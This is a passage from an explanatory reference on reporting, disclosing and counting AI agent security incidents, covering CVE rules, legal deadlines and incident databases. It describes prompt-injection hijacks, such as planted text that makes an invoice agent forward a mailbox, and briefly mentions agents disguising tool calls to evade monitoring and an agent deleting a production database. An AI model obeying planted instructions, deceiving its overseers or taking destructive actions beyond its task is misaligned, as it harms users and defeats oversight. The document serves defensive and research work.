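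Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a public catalogue that gives each security flaw a number, so that vendors, customers and security tools can refer to the same one. Authorized organizations, many of them vendors, assign the numbers under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026). The current version took effect on 25 August 2026. Several of its rules affect agents:

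- A condition with no security impact, such as greater access for an attacker, should not count as a vulnerability. This excludes the honest misreading.
- An assigner may not base its decision solely on the type of technology, such as AI or cloud software.
- The ability to get past an inherently imperfect detector is not normally a vulnerability. An injection that fools a classifier needs some further effect to earn a number.
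- A product that was never publicly available should not get a number. If the company built the invoice agent for its own use, only a flaw in the commercial software inside it could get one.
- Assigners should number a flaw whether or not a fix exists.

The assigner with the most appropriate scope, usually the vendor, gets the first opportunity to number a flaw. If the flaw is already public and the vendor declines or does not respond within 72 hours, a supervising organization decides whether it is a vulnerability and, if so, has another assigner number it. If the flaw is still private and the vendor denies that it is a vulnerability, the finder has to use the dispute procedure. Finders can therefore get an independent decision sooner by publishing, which is an awkward incentive when the publication would give attackers a sentence they can reuse.

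Under another rule, products that are vulnerable because they use another product's functionality each get their own CVE number if there is a secure way to use that functionality, and share one number if there isn't. Fifty agents that obey planted text could therefore count as fifty flaws or as one flaw in the model they all use. Designs such as CaMeL suggest that developers can use a model without letting planted text choose the agent's actions, which favours separate numbers. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* report a similar view from its AI working group, which found that most issues arise in the applications of models rather than in the models themselves. When assigners are unsure, the rules recommend separate numbers.

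Agreement on which AI flaws should get CVE numbers has been slow. In January 2025, the CVE Program (2025) reported "surprisingly mixed results" from a survey of the working group's members on this question. The group later drafted a playbook that covers prompt injection. Meanwhile, vendors have numbered some clear cases. One is a flaw in the code-hosting product GitLab that let an attacker extract the contents of a private issue. The catalogue links it to CWE-1427, MITRE's category for prompt injection. A researcher reported the flaw through GitLab's bug bounty, and it received a CVSS score of 6.4.

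### Fixes that customers never hear about

A vendor that runs an agent on its own servers can repair it without customers installing anything, and may see no reason to announce the repair. Microsoft took this position in 2025 on the fault that let Copilot read files without recording it in the audit log. According to the user who reported the fault, Microsoft declined to assign a CVE number because the fix would reach customers automatically. Yet Microsoft had assigned one to EchoLeak, which it also fixed on its own servers.

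Customers needed to know that they could not rely on audit log entries from before the fix. A vendor has some justification for staying silent when customers have nothing to do and an announcement would only help attackers, but that argument does not work for an audit log. The current CVE rules recommend disclosing a flaw and assigning it a CVE number when it requires "action or risk assessment by parties other than the CNA or Supplier", as this one did. But this is only a recommendation, and vendors have considerable room to decide what customers need to assess.

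The 2026 dispute between Zenity and AWS was over AgentCore's broad default role. The CVE rules recommend treating insecure defaults as vulnerabilities, but allow an exception for those that are consistently well documented and widely known. AWS can cite its published warnings, while Zenity can reply that many customers keep whatever role the tool creates. Whoever is right, customers investigating an incident need to know when AWS narrowed the role.

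Customers can use contracts to depend less on such announcements. The company could require its agent vendor to report any fix that affects the privacy of its data or the reliability of its logs, and to give the dates when the fault began and ended.

### One form for every flaw

Some researchers think that reporters should not have to sort flaws. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) build on a 2025 proposal in *FLARE-AI*, which presents a single form for every kind of AI flaw. They compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, including vendors, security agencies and incident databases. The systems differed in what they accepted and in how long their forms were. OpenAI's security form had 7 fields, and the form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, had 53. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports. Researchers who found a flaw in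 several vendors' models had to fill in a different form for each vendor.

FLARE-AI has six required fields and up to 30 in all. It begins with three yes-or-no questions:

1. Has the flaw already caused harm?
2. Could someone with bad intent use it?
3. Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

The first two answers determine which questions come next. If the third answer is yes, the form directs the reporter to the proper authorities, since even possessing the evidence may be a crime. The reporter can keep the finished report private or have the system send it to chosen vendors, agencies and databases. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) similarly proposes coordination centres that forward reports by tag. Meta, for instance, could subscribe to all reports tagged with its Llama 3.3 model.

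A common form has advantages for the cases in this reference. The bookkeeper who discovers a strange payment does not know whether a smudge or a criminal caused it, and should not have to choose a category before reporting it. With separate channels, reports of some harms also have nowhere to go. Piao and colleagues found that discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the public incidents involving vendors in their sample, while about 5% of the vendors accepted reports about them. News coverage probably inflates the first figure, but the gap is still wide.

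The disadvantages are greatest for hijacks. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers, and they designed FLARE-AI not to store reports by default. Even so, each extra recipient could leak an injection during an embargo. The volume of reports is also a problem. At a July 2026 forum held by the CVE Program (2026), participants described growing queues, duplicates and hallucinated findings in reports written with AI. Those reports covered ordinary software bugs, and adding every wrong chatbot answer to the same queue would make urgent hijacks harder to find.

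FLARE-AI mostly supports using a single intake process for both kinds of error, then handling them separately. Its question about bad intent sorts reports soon after they arrive, but the split doesn't exactly match the one between corrupted-output and control-hijacking errors. A misreading that no attacker caused but a fraudster could exploit would get a "yes", which is sensible because it also needs an embargo. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the form increases reporting or speeds up repairs.

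### Legal duties

Embargoes and vendors' preferences do not suspend legal deadlines. The main duties apply to different organizations, and most would not apply to the company that only uses the invoice agent.

| Law | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | The organization responsible for the data, to its data-protection authority | A security breach that exposes, alters or destroys personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours after becoming aware of it |
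| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers of models with systemic risk, to the EU's AI Office | A serious incident | Without undue delay |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's provider, to a national authority | A serious incident linked to the system | At most 15 days, 10 after a death, 2 for the gravest disruptions |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | The product's manufacturer, to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency | A flaw that attackers are exploiting, or a severe incident affecting the product's security | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 |
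| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

The GDPR is the law most likely to affect the company itself. It covers accidental as well as unlawful disclosure, so it applies whether a planted line caused the agent to send out employees' emails or the agent did so unprompted. The overpayment would not normally trigger it, because no personal data was disclosed, but a misread address that sent one employee's payslip to another might. If the risk to people is high, the company must also tell them directly, without undue delay.

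The 72 hours begin when the company is reasonably certain that a breach has occurred, even if it has not found the cause, so it cannot wait for the replays. It may send the information in stages. In the first notice, it can report that an agent sent correspondence to an unknown address and that it is investigating the cause.

The AI Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, so either kind of error could cause one. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents since August 2025. The start date for high-risk systems is less certain because the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the rules, which were originally due to apply from August 2026. Whenever those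 rules start, the company would have no duty under them, because paying suppliers is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The list does include screening job applicants.

The Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to separating the two errors. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers of software and connected devices sold in the EU have had to report a vulnerability once they have reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it. A hijack of customers' agents could meet that test, but ordinary errors by a document reader could not. A researcher's demonstration does not count as exploitation, so EchoLeak would not have triggered this duty, based on what Microsoft reported. The manufacturer must also inform affected users, which limits how quietly it can fix an exploited flaw.

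SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets a much higher threshold. Its critical safety incidents include death or injury from the theft of a model's weights or from loss of control over a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than a billion dollars of damage. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. An incident can qualify without an attacker. Neither the forwarded mailbox nor the overpayment comes close to qualifying. The agents that disguised their tool calls before the Hugging Face break-in came closer, though lawyers could dispute whether that deception showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

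FLARE-AI does not produce filings for any particular regulator, so a company that uses it still has to file its legal reports separately. Contracts with customers, banks and insurers may set shorter deadlines than these laws do.

### Whom to tell in each case

The table applies this to the four cells of the grid, for a company that is subject to EU data-protection law and bought its agent and document reader from outside vendors. If the cause is not yet known, the company should follow the row for the forwarded mailbox until the evidence rules out an attack. It should also follow that row if an honest supplier's remark hijacked the agent, because a criminal could copy the remark, but it can leave out the report to the police. In either attack, the company should phone the apparent sender on a number it already had, since the attacker may control the sender's email.

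| Case | Whom to tell | How soon | In what detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attacker, wrong content: the agent pays 14,000 for a bill of 1,400 | The supplier, the bank and anyone who relied on the figure | The same day | The correct amount and a request for repayment |
| | The document reader's vendor | Within days, with no embargo unless a fraudster could exploit the error | The page, the reader's text, the version and the number of bills affected |
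| Attacker, wrong content: the agent pays a forged invoice | The bank, the real supplier and the police | At once, while the bank may still be able to stop the payment | The account number, the invoice and the payment record |
| | The agent's vendor, if an instruction or hidden text changed the payment | Within a day, privately | The exact planted text and the replay results |
| No attacker, action outside the task: the agent sends correspondence to a bookkeeping service | The service that received it | At once | Which messages to delete, and a request to confirm the deletion |
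| | The data-protection authority and, if the risk is high, the people affected | 72 hours for the authority, without undue delay for the people | Whose data left, where it went and what the company has done, with the cause if known |
| | The agent's vendor | Within days, privately | The trace with personal data removed, the task and the agent's permissions |
| Attacker, action outside the task: small print makes the agent forward the mailbox | The agent's vendor | Within a day, privately, with a proposed publication date | The exact planted text, the trace with personal data removed, the model version and the success rate in replays |
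| | The data-protection authority and, if the risk is high, the people affected | 72 hours for the authority, without undue delay for the people | The data exposed and how people can protect themselves, without the planted text in letters to individuals |
| | The police | As soon as the company has saved the evidence | The original email, its technical headers and the receiving address |
| | Other users and the public | After the fix or on the agreed date, sooner if attacks continue | The mechanism and the protective steps, without text that others could reuse |

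## Recording and counting incidents

After telling the people affected, the company can also send the case to a public database, where people who build or test agents can compare it with others. The comparison works only if everyone records the same facts in the same way, but *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) notes that there is still no standard for reporting AI agent security incidents.

### Separate fields

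Besides the answers to the four questions used to classify a case, a usable record needs separate fields for

- who acted, the agent or a person who relied on its output
- what triggered the action
- whether a real party suffered harm
- how the event became public.

Each field needs an "unknown" option that is distinct from "no". The Agent Incident Registry by Kumar and colleagues, which includes several of the cases classified earlier, has 487 records. For 390 of them, the sources don't establish whether a safeguard worked. Entering "no safeguard" for all of these would make 80% of the incidents appear to involve unprotected agents. According to Ezell and colleagues, one reason for such gaps is that reporting to public databases is voluntary, so reports usually leave out sensitive material such as the agent's reasoning text.

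The coder also has to decide what counts as one incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the unsettled questions. If a new invoice layout makes a document reader misread 30 bills, the company could report one defect or 30 overpayments. Kumar and colleagues would probably enter one record, because they count events and campaigns, not victims. The record should therefore have a separate field for the number of affected payments.

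### The Agent Incident Registry

Kumar and colleagues searched 17 types of source, from vulnerability catalogues to court records, and found 602 candidates. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. Each record needs a verbatim quotation from a source they could open. The quotation proves that someone reported the event, but not that every detail of the report is right.

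Each record has one of four causal roles. In 380 records the agent acted, and in 69 the AI system was the target. In 36 a person acted on the AI's output, and in the other 2 someone only got the system to produce a response. A separate field gives the disclosure class, meaning how the event came to light:

| Disclosure class | Records | With realized harm |
|---|---|---|
| In the wild (an attack or attempt that someone observed) | 110 | 92 (84%) |
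| Safety failure (no attacker supplied the trigger) | 92 | 87 (95%) |
| Responsible disclosure | 199 | 2 (1%) |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 (3%) |

The safety-failure class depends on both how the event surfaced and whether there was an attacker. A company that copies the scheme should separately record whether there was an attacker.

One curator made or settled the original labels. A second person then checked all 487 records, but could see the original labels while doing so. The team works for a company that sells security products for agents, and they disclose this as a conflict of interest that could affect which cases they collected and how they coded them. They plan a correction process independent of the company, but it was not running when they froze the data. Outsiders can still check individual records using the quotations and source links.

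### Why the shares cannot rank the dangers

An event's class largely determines whether its record includes harm, so the table does not show that failures without an attacker are the most dangerous or that flaws found by researchers hardly matter. Researchers normally report a flaw before anyone exploits it, whereas a failure without an attacker usually becomes news because it hurt someone. The payment of 14,000, for example, would have gone unreported if the bank had held it back.

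The overall share of records with realized harm, 184 of 487 or 38%, has the same weakness. If researchers published another 200 harmless demonstrations, the share would fall to 27%, even though no company would be safer. One research site supplied 75 of the 336 records in which a generative AI system acted. Removing the ten largest sources from those 336 records raises the share with realized harm from 24% to 40%. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry*, the catalogue's website, warns that "counts track who publishes, not who gets attacked".

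A smaller list from the evaluation organization METR, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, has a similar bias, because a lab that published nothing would look safest on it. Of the 24 incidents it draws from public documents, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the reports that accompany its models, and 3 from an OpenAI blog post.

The similar numbers of realized harms from attacks (92) and from failures without an attacker (87) don't show that the two are equally common, because nobody knows what fraction of either becomes public. If one harmful attack in 10 became public but only one harmful failure in 1,000, the true totals would be 920 attacks and 87,000 failures. If those rates were reversed, the totals would be 92,000 attacks and 870 failures.

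A second catalogue has a much larger share of incidents with no attacker. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) collected 253 incidents reported since January 2025 and kept the 199 that met its criteria, one of which was that the harm came from an action the agent chose. Of the 72 that caused harm in the wild, 62 (86%) had no attacker. The nearest comparable group in the registry is the 81 records in which a generative system acted and caused realized harm, and only 34 of those (42%) are safety failures. Part of the gap is probably due to scope, because the second catalogue excluded agents that did what a malicious owner wanted.

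Their catalogue also shows that the choice of evidence can reverse a conclusion about prompt injection, which accounts for 76 of the 89 attacks that researchers demonstrated on real products but only 2 of the 72 incidents that caused harm in the wild. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, found a similar conflict. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first among 20 risks and misinformation thirteenth, but in incident records they ranked twelfth and second. Many of the misinformation records describe deepfakes and propaganda, which may not have come from an agent. Lambros and Wilson also suggest that defences keep many injections out of the records, so a low count may partly reflect successful protection.

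Comparing dangers requires knowing how often agents met each hazard as well as how often harm followed. To address this, Wang, Alam and colleagues rebuilt 96 incidents as offline tests. Most tests had a control version that lacked only the suspected cause, and five models ran each version three times. The table shows how often the models caused harm when the suspected cause was present.

| Type of rebuilt incident | Harmful runs, range across the five models |
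|---|---|
| No attacker | 20% to 31% |
| Instructions in untrusted content | 0% to 28% |
| Malicious or altered tools and packages | 49% to 73% |

Every model did worse without an attacker than with planted instructions, although the gap was only one point for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In the controls, the models caused harm in at most 1% of all runs. These rates have a proper denominator, but they still depend on which incidents the team rebuilt. Developers may also have trained their models against the reported injections.

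### Which fields come close to the two errors

The registry's main fields do not separate corrupted-output errors from control-hijacking errors. By its coding rules, the four invoice cases would probably look like this:

| Case | Causal role | Disclosure class |
|---|---|---|
| The agent pays 14,000 for a bill of 1,400 | Agent acted | Safety failure |
| The agent sends correspondence to a bookkeeping service unprompted | Agent acted | Safety failure |
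| The agent pays a forged invoice | Agent acted | In the wild |
| Small print makes the agent forward the mailbox | Agent acted | In the wild |

The disclosure class distinguishes cases with an attacker from those without one. Neither field records whether the agent stayed within its task, so the misreading gets the same codes as the unprompted action, and the forged invoice gets the same codes as the hijacking.

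The 36 records in which a person acted on what the AI produced are the closest match for corrupted-output errors. A wrong answer from an airline's chatbot belongs in this group, and the case of the invented package name seems to be there already. But using 36 as the total number of corrupted-output errors would leave out every case in which an agent paid a wrong amount by itself.

To count control hijackings, an analyst could select the records in which the agent acted and the trigger was an indirect prompt injection. That would include notes that only changed a payee, which are outcome manipulation, and miss an unwanted email set off by an honest remark. Another 113 records have a trigger in the catch-all category "other".

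By coincidence, Kumar and colleagues also marked the causal role as debatable in 113 records. Of these, 65 are among the 380 labeled as cases in which the agent acted. The other 48 are among the 107 records in the remaining three roles, so almost half of those labels are open to dispute. Relabeling the disputed records could put the share of agent-acted records with realized harm as low as 27% or as high as 42%, compared with 33% under the current labels. The group of 36 could change much more in relative terms because it is so small.

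Wang, Alam and colleagues' root causes come closer. The forwarded mailbox would count as "untrusted instruction" (82 of their 199 incidents). The overpayment would count as "wrong target" (25), which covers acting on the wrong account, amount or database. A false statement that someone relied on is "fabrication" (6). Unprompted actions fall mostly under "goal overreach" (27), "unchecked authority" (27) and "instruction disregard" (8). But the scheme allows only one root cause per incident, so it can't fully describe an invoice that both changes the payee and makes the agent forward mail.

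### What InjecAgent leaves out

The registry can't measure how often agents fail, but it can reveal kinds of failure that a test doesn't cover. Kumar and colleagues used it to audit InjecAgent, a 2024 benchmark for indirect prompt injection. InjecAgent combines 17 tools a user might call with 62 attacks, making 1,054 cases. In every case, an attacker has planted an instruction in a tool's result.

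They sorted the cases by the registry's 12 attack surfaces, meaning the kinds of system involved in an incident. They assigned 434 cases to enterprise assistants, 434 to browser agents, 186 to coding agents and none to the other nine. This took some judgement, since InjecAgent runs all its cases in one generic framework.

The lack of test cases with no attacker is a firmer finding, because the registry has 92 failures of this kind, 87 of which caused actual harm. An agent could resist all 1,054 injections and still pay 14,000 for a bill of 1,400. To cover this gap, testers would have to vary the workload, the permissions and the state of the system without planting an attack. For the invoice agent, they could use a smudged total or a purchase order that doesn't match the bill. Kumar and colleagues caution that the number of records of each kind should not determine how many tests to write.

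### What the general databases record

Three well-known databases cover AI incidents of every kind. The AI Incident Database collects public reports and lets outside groups add their own classifications. The OECD runs a monitor based on news articles. The MIT AI Risk Repository's tracker uses a language model to reclassify the AI Incident Database's reports.

| Database | Who or what assigns the labels | Main fields |
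|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Outside groups, each with its own scheme | Harm, sector and autonomy in one scheme; the system's goal, technology and technical failure in another |
| OECD monitor | Language models | Incident or hazard, type of harm, severity, people affected, country |
| MIT tracker | A language model | Whether a human or an AI caused the event, intent, timing, type of risk, severity in ten categories of harm |

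The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* includes the MIT classification as well as the two schemes in the table. The scheme with the harm and autonomy fields comes from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Two annotators classified each incident independently, and the database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* shows that they could answer "maybe" to many questions. For autonomy, they distinguished systems that act without human oversight, systems that a person can override, and systems that only inform a person's decision. CSET classified nearly 300 incidents before it stopped this work in June 2024. Sidhu and colleagues report that nobody has applied any of the schemes to the whole database.

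Similar fields about intent can have opposite values for the same incident. The CSET scheme records whether someone developed or deployed the AI system to do the harm. For the forwarded mailbox the value is no, because the company deployed the agent to pay bills. The MIT tracker records whether the cause was intentional, and the value would presumably be yes because the attacker planned it. About half of all incidents in the MIT AI Risk Repository are labeled intentional. That share is not an estimate of how many were hijackings, since the most common purpose of the systems involved is making deepfake videos.

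OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that when articles about an event differ, the event gets the label most of them support. Articles that appear more than four days later are likely to become a separate event, so a long-running story can be counted more than once. The monitor has no published field for what triggered an agent's action. For example, OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) attributes the deletion to a misinterpreted task, but only in its written summary.

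Labels from language models also vary in quality. In *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, Mylius (2025) estimated from spot checks of the MIT tracker that about 20% of incidents had severity ratings that differed from a human's by one or two points. The tracker's developers now report that its labels agree with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other.

A single database may miss many relevant cases. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared incidents with "agent" in the title in two public repositories, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. The AI Incident Database had 16 and AIAAIC had 20, but only 6 were in both. If the lists were independent random samples, this overlap would imply a total of about 20 × 16 / 6, or 53 incidents. The real number is probably higher, because both lists rely on press coverage, so they tend to miss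 the same unreported incidents.

### Testing whether two coders agree

A blind test could measure whether people can reliably tell the two errors apart:

1. Choose 100 harmful actions from documented incidents, about half of which seem to be hijackings.
2. Give two coders the same definitions and evidence, but remove existing labels and headlines that use words like "hijack".
3. Have each coder label every action without consulting the other, with "neither" and "not known" among the options.
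4. Compare the labels before the coders discuss them.

Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that both coders put every action into one of the two main categories:

| | Coder B: corrupted output | Coder B: control hijacking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: corrupted output | 50 | 12 | 62 |
| Coder A: control hijacking | 8 | 30 | 38 |
| Total | 58 | 42 | 100 |

They agree on 80 of the 100, but they would agree on some even if they labelled at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *P*ₒ is the observed agreement and *P*ₑ the agreement expected by chance, then

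κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ).

Here *P*ₑ is 0.62 × 0.58 + 0.38 × 0.42, or 0.52, so κ is 0.58. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. With only 100 actions, the 95% interval runs from about 0.42 to 0.75.

The sample should contain similar numbers of both errors because κ falls when one category is rare, even if the coders are just as accurate. Two coders who each mislabel 10% of actions at random would reach a κ of 0.64 if half the actions were hijackings, but only 0.25 if 5% were. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) gives an example from a study of how organizations respond to AI incidents. Two annotators agreed on whether a response involved protections against conflicts of interest in 291 of 300 records, but κ was only 0.17 because both applied the label to only one record, and nine others received it from only one annotator. Anyone who runs the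 test should therefore publish the full table of agreements and disagreements along with κ.

Nobody appears to have published a test in which people sort real incidents into these two categories. The closest is by Wang, Alam and colleagues, who had a language model relabel the 72 incidents in their catalogue that caused harm in the wild, without showing it the existing labels. The new labels matched the existing ones on whether there was an attacker for 66 incidents (κ = 0.68) and on the root cause for 55 (κ = 0.70). The two values of κ are similar because κ adjusts for chance agreement, which would be about 74% on the attacker but only 21% on the root cause. The original labels also came from language models, so both sets may contain the same mistakes. One of the researchers read 30 incidents from the full catalogue and agreed with the attacker and root-cause labels in all of them.

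In a related study, two researchers on Wang, Zhu and colleagues' team independently coded 139 incidents for 12 types of failure. Their agreement (κ) ranged from 0.74 to 0.93. The types mostly concern what users could see, stop or undo. One type, "boundary violation", would cover both the forwarded mailbox and the correspondence sent to a bookkeeping service.

In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for indirect prompt injection, human annotators judged whether a planted instruction had changed what an agent did. Their agreement reached a κ of 0.85, but they could see the task, the planted text and the transcript of each test run. By contrast, *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) reports only moderate agreement on the type of failure in a sample of 150 real incidents involving children.

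The difference may come from the evidence or from the categories, and a test with two pairs of coders could help show which. One pair would get each incident's full file, including the trace, and the other would get only the press reports. If only the pair with the press reports often disagreed with each other, better records would probably solve the problem. If both pairs often disagreed, the definitions would need revising.
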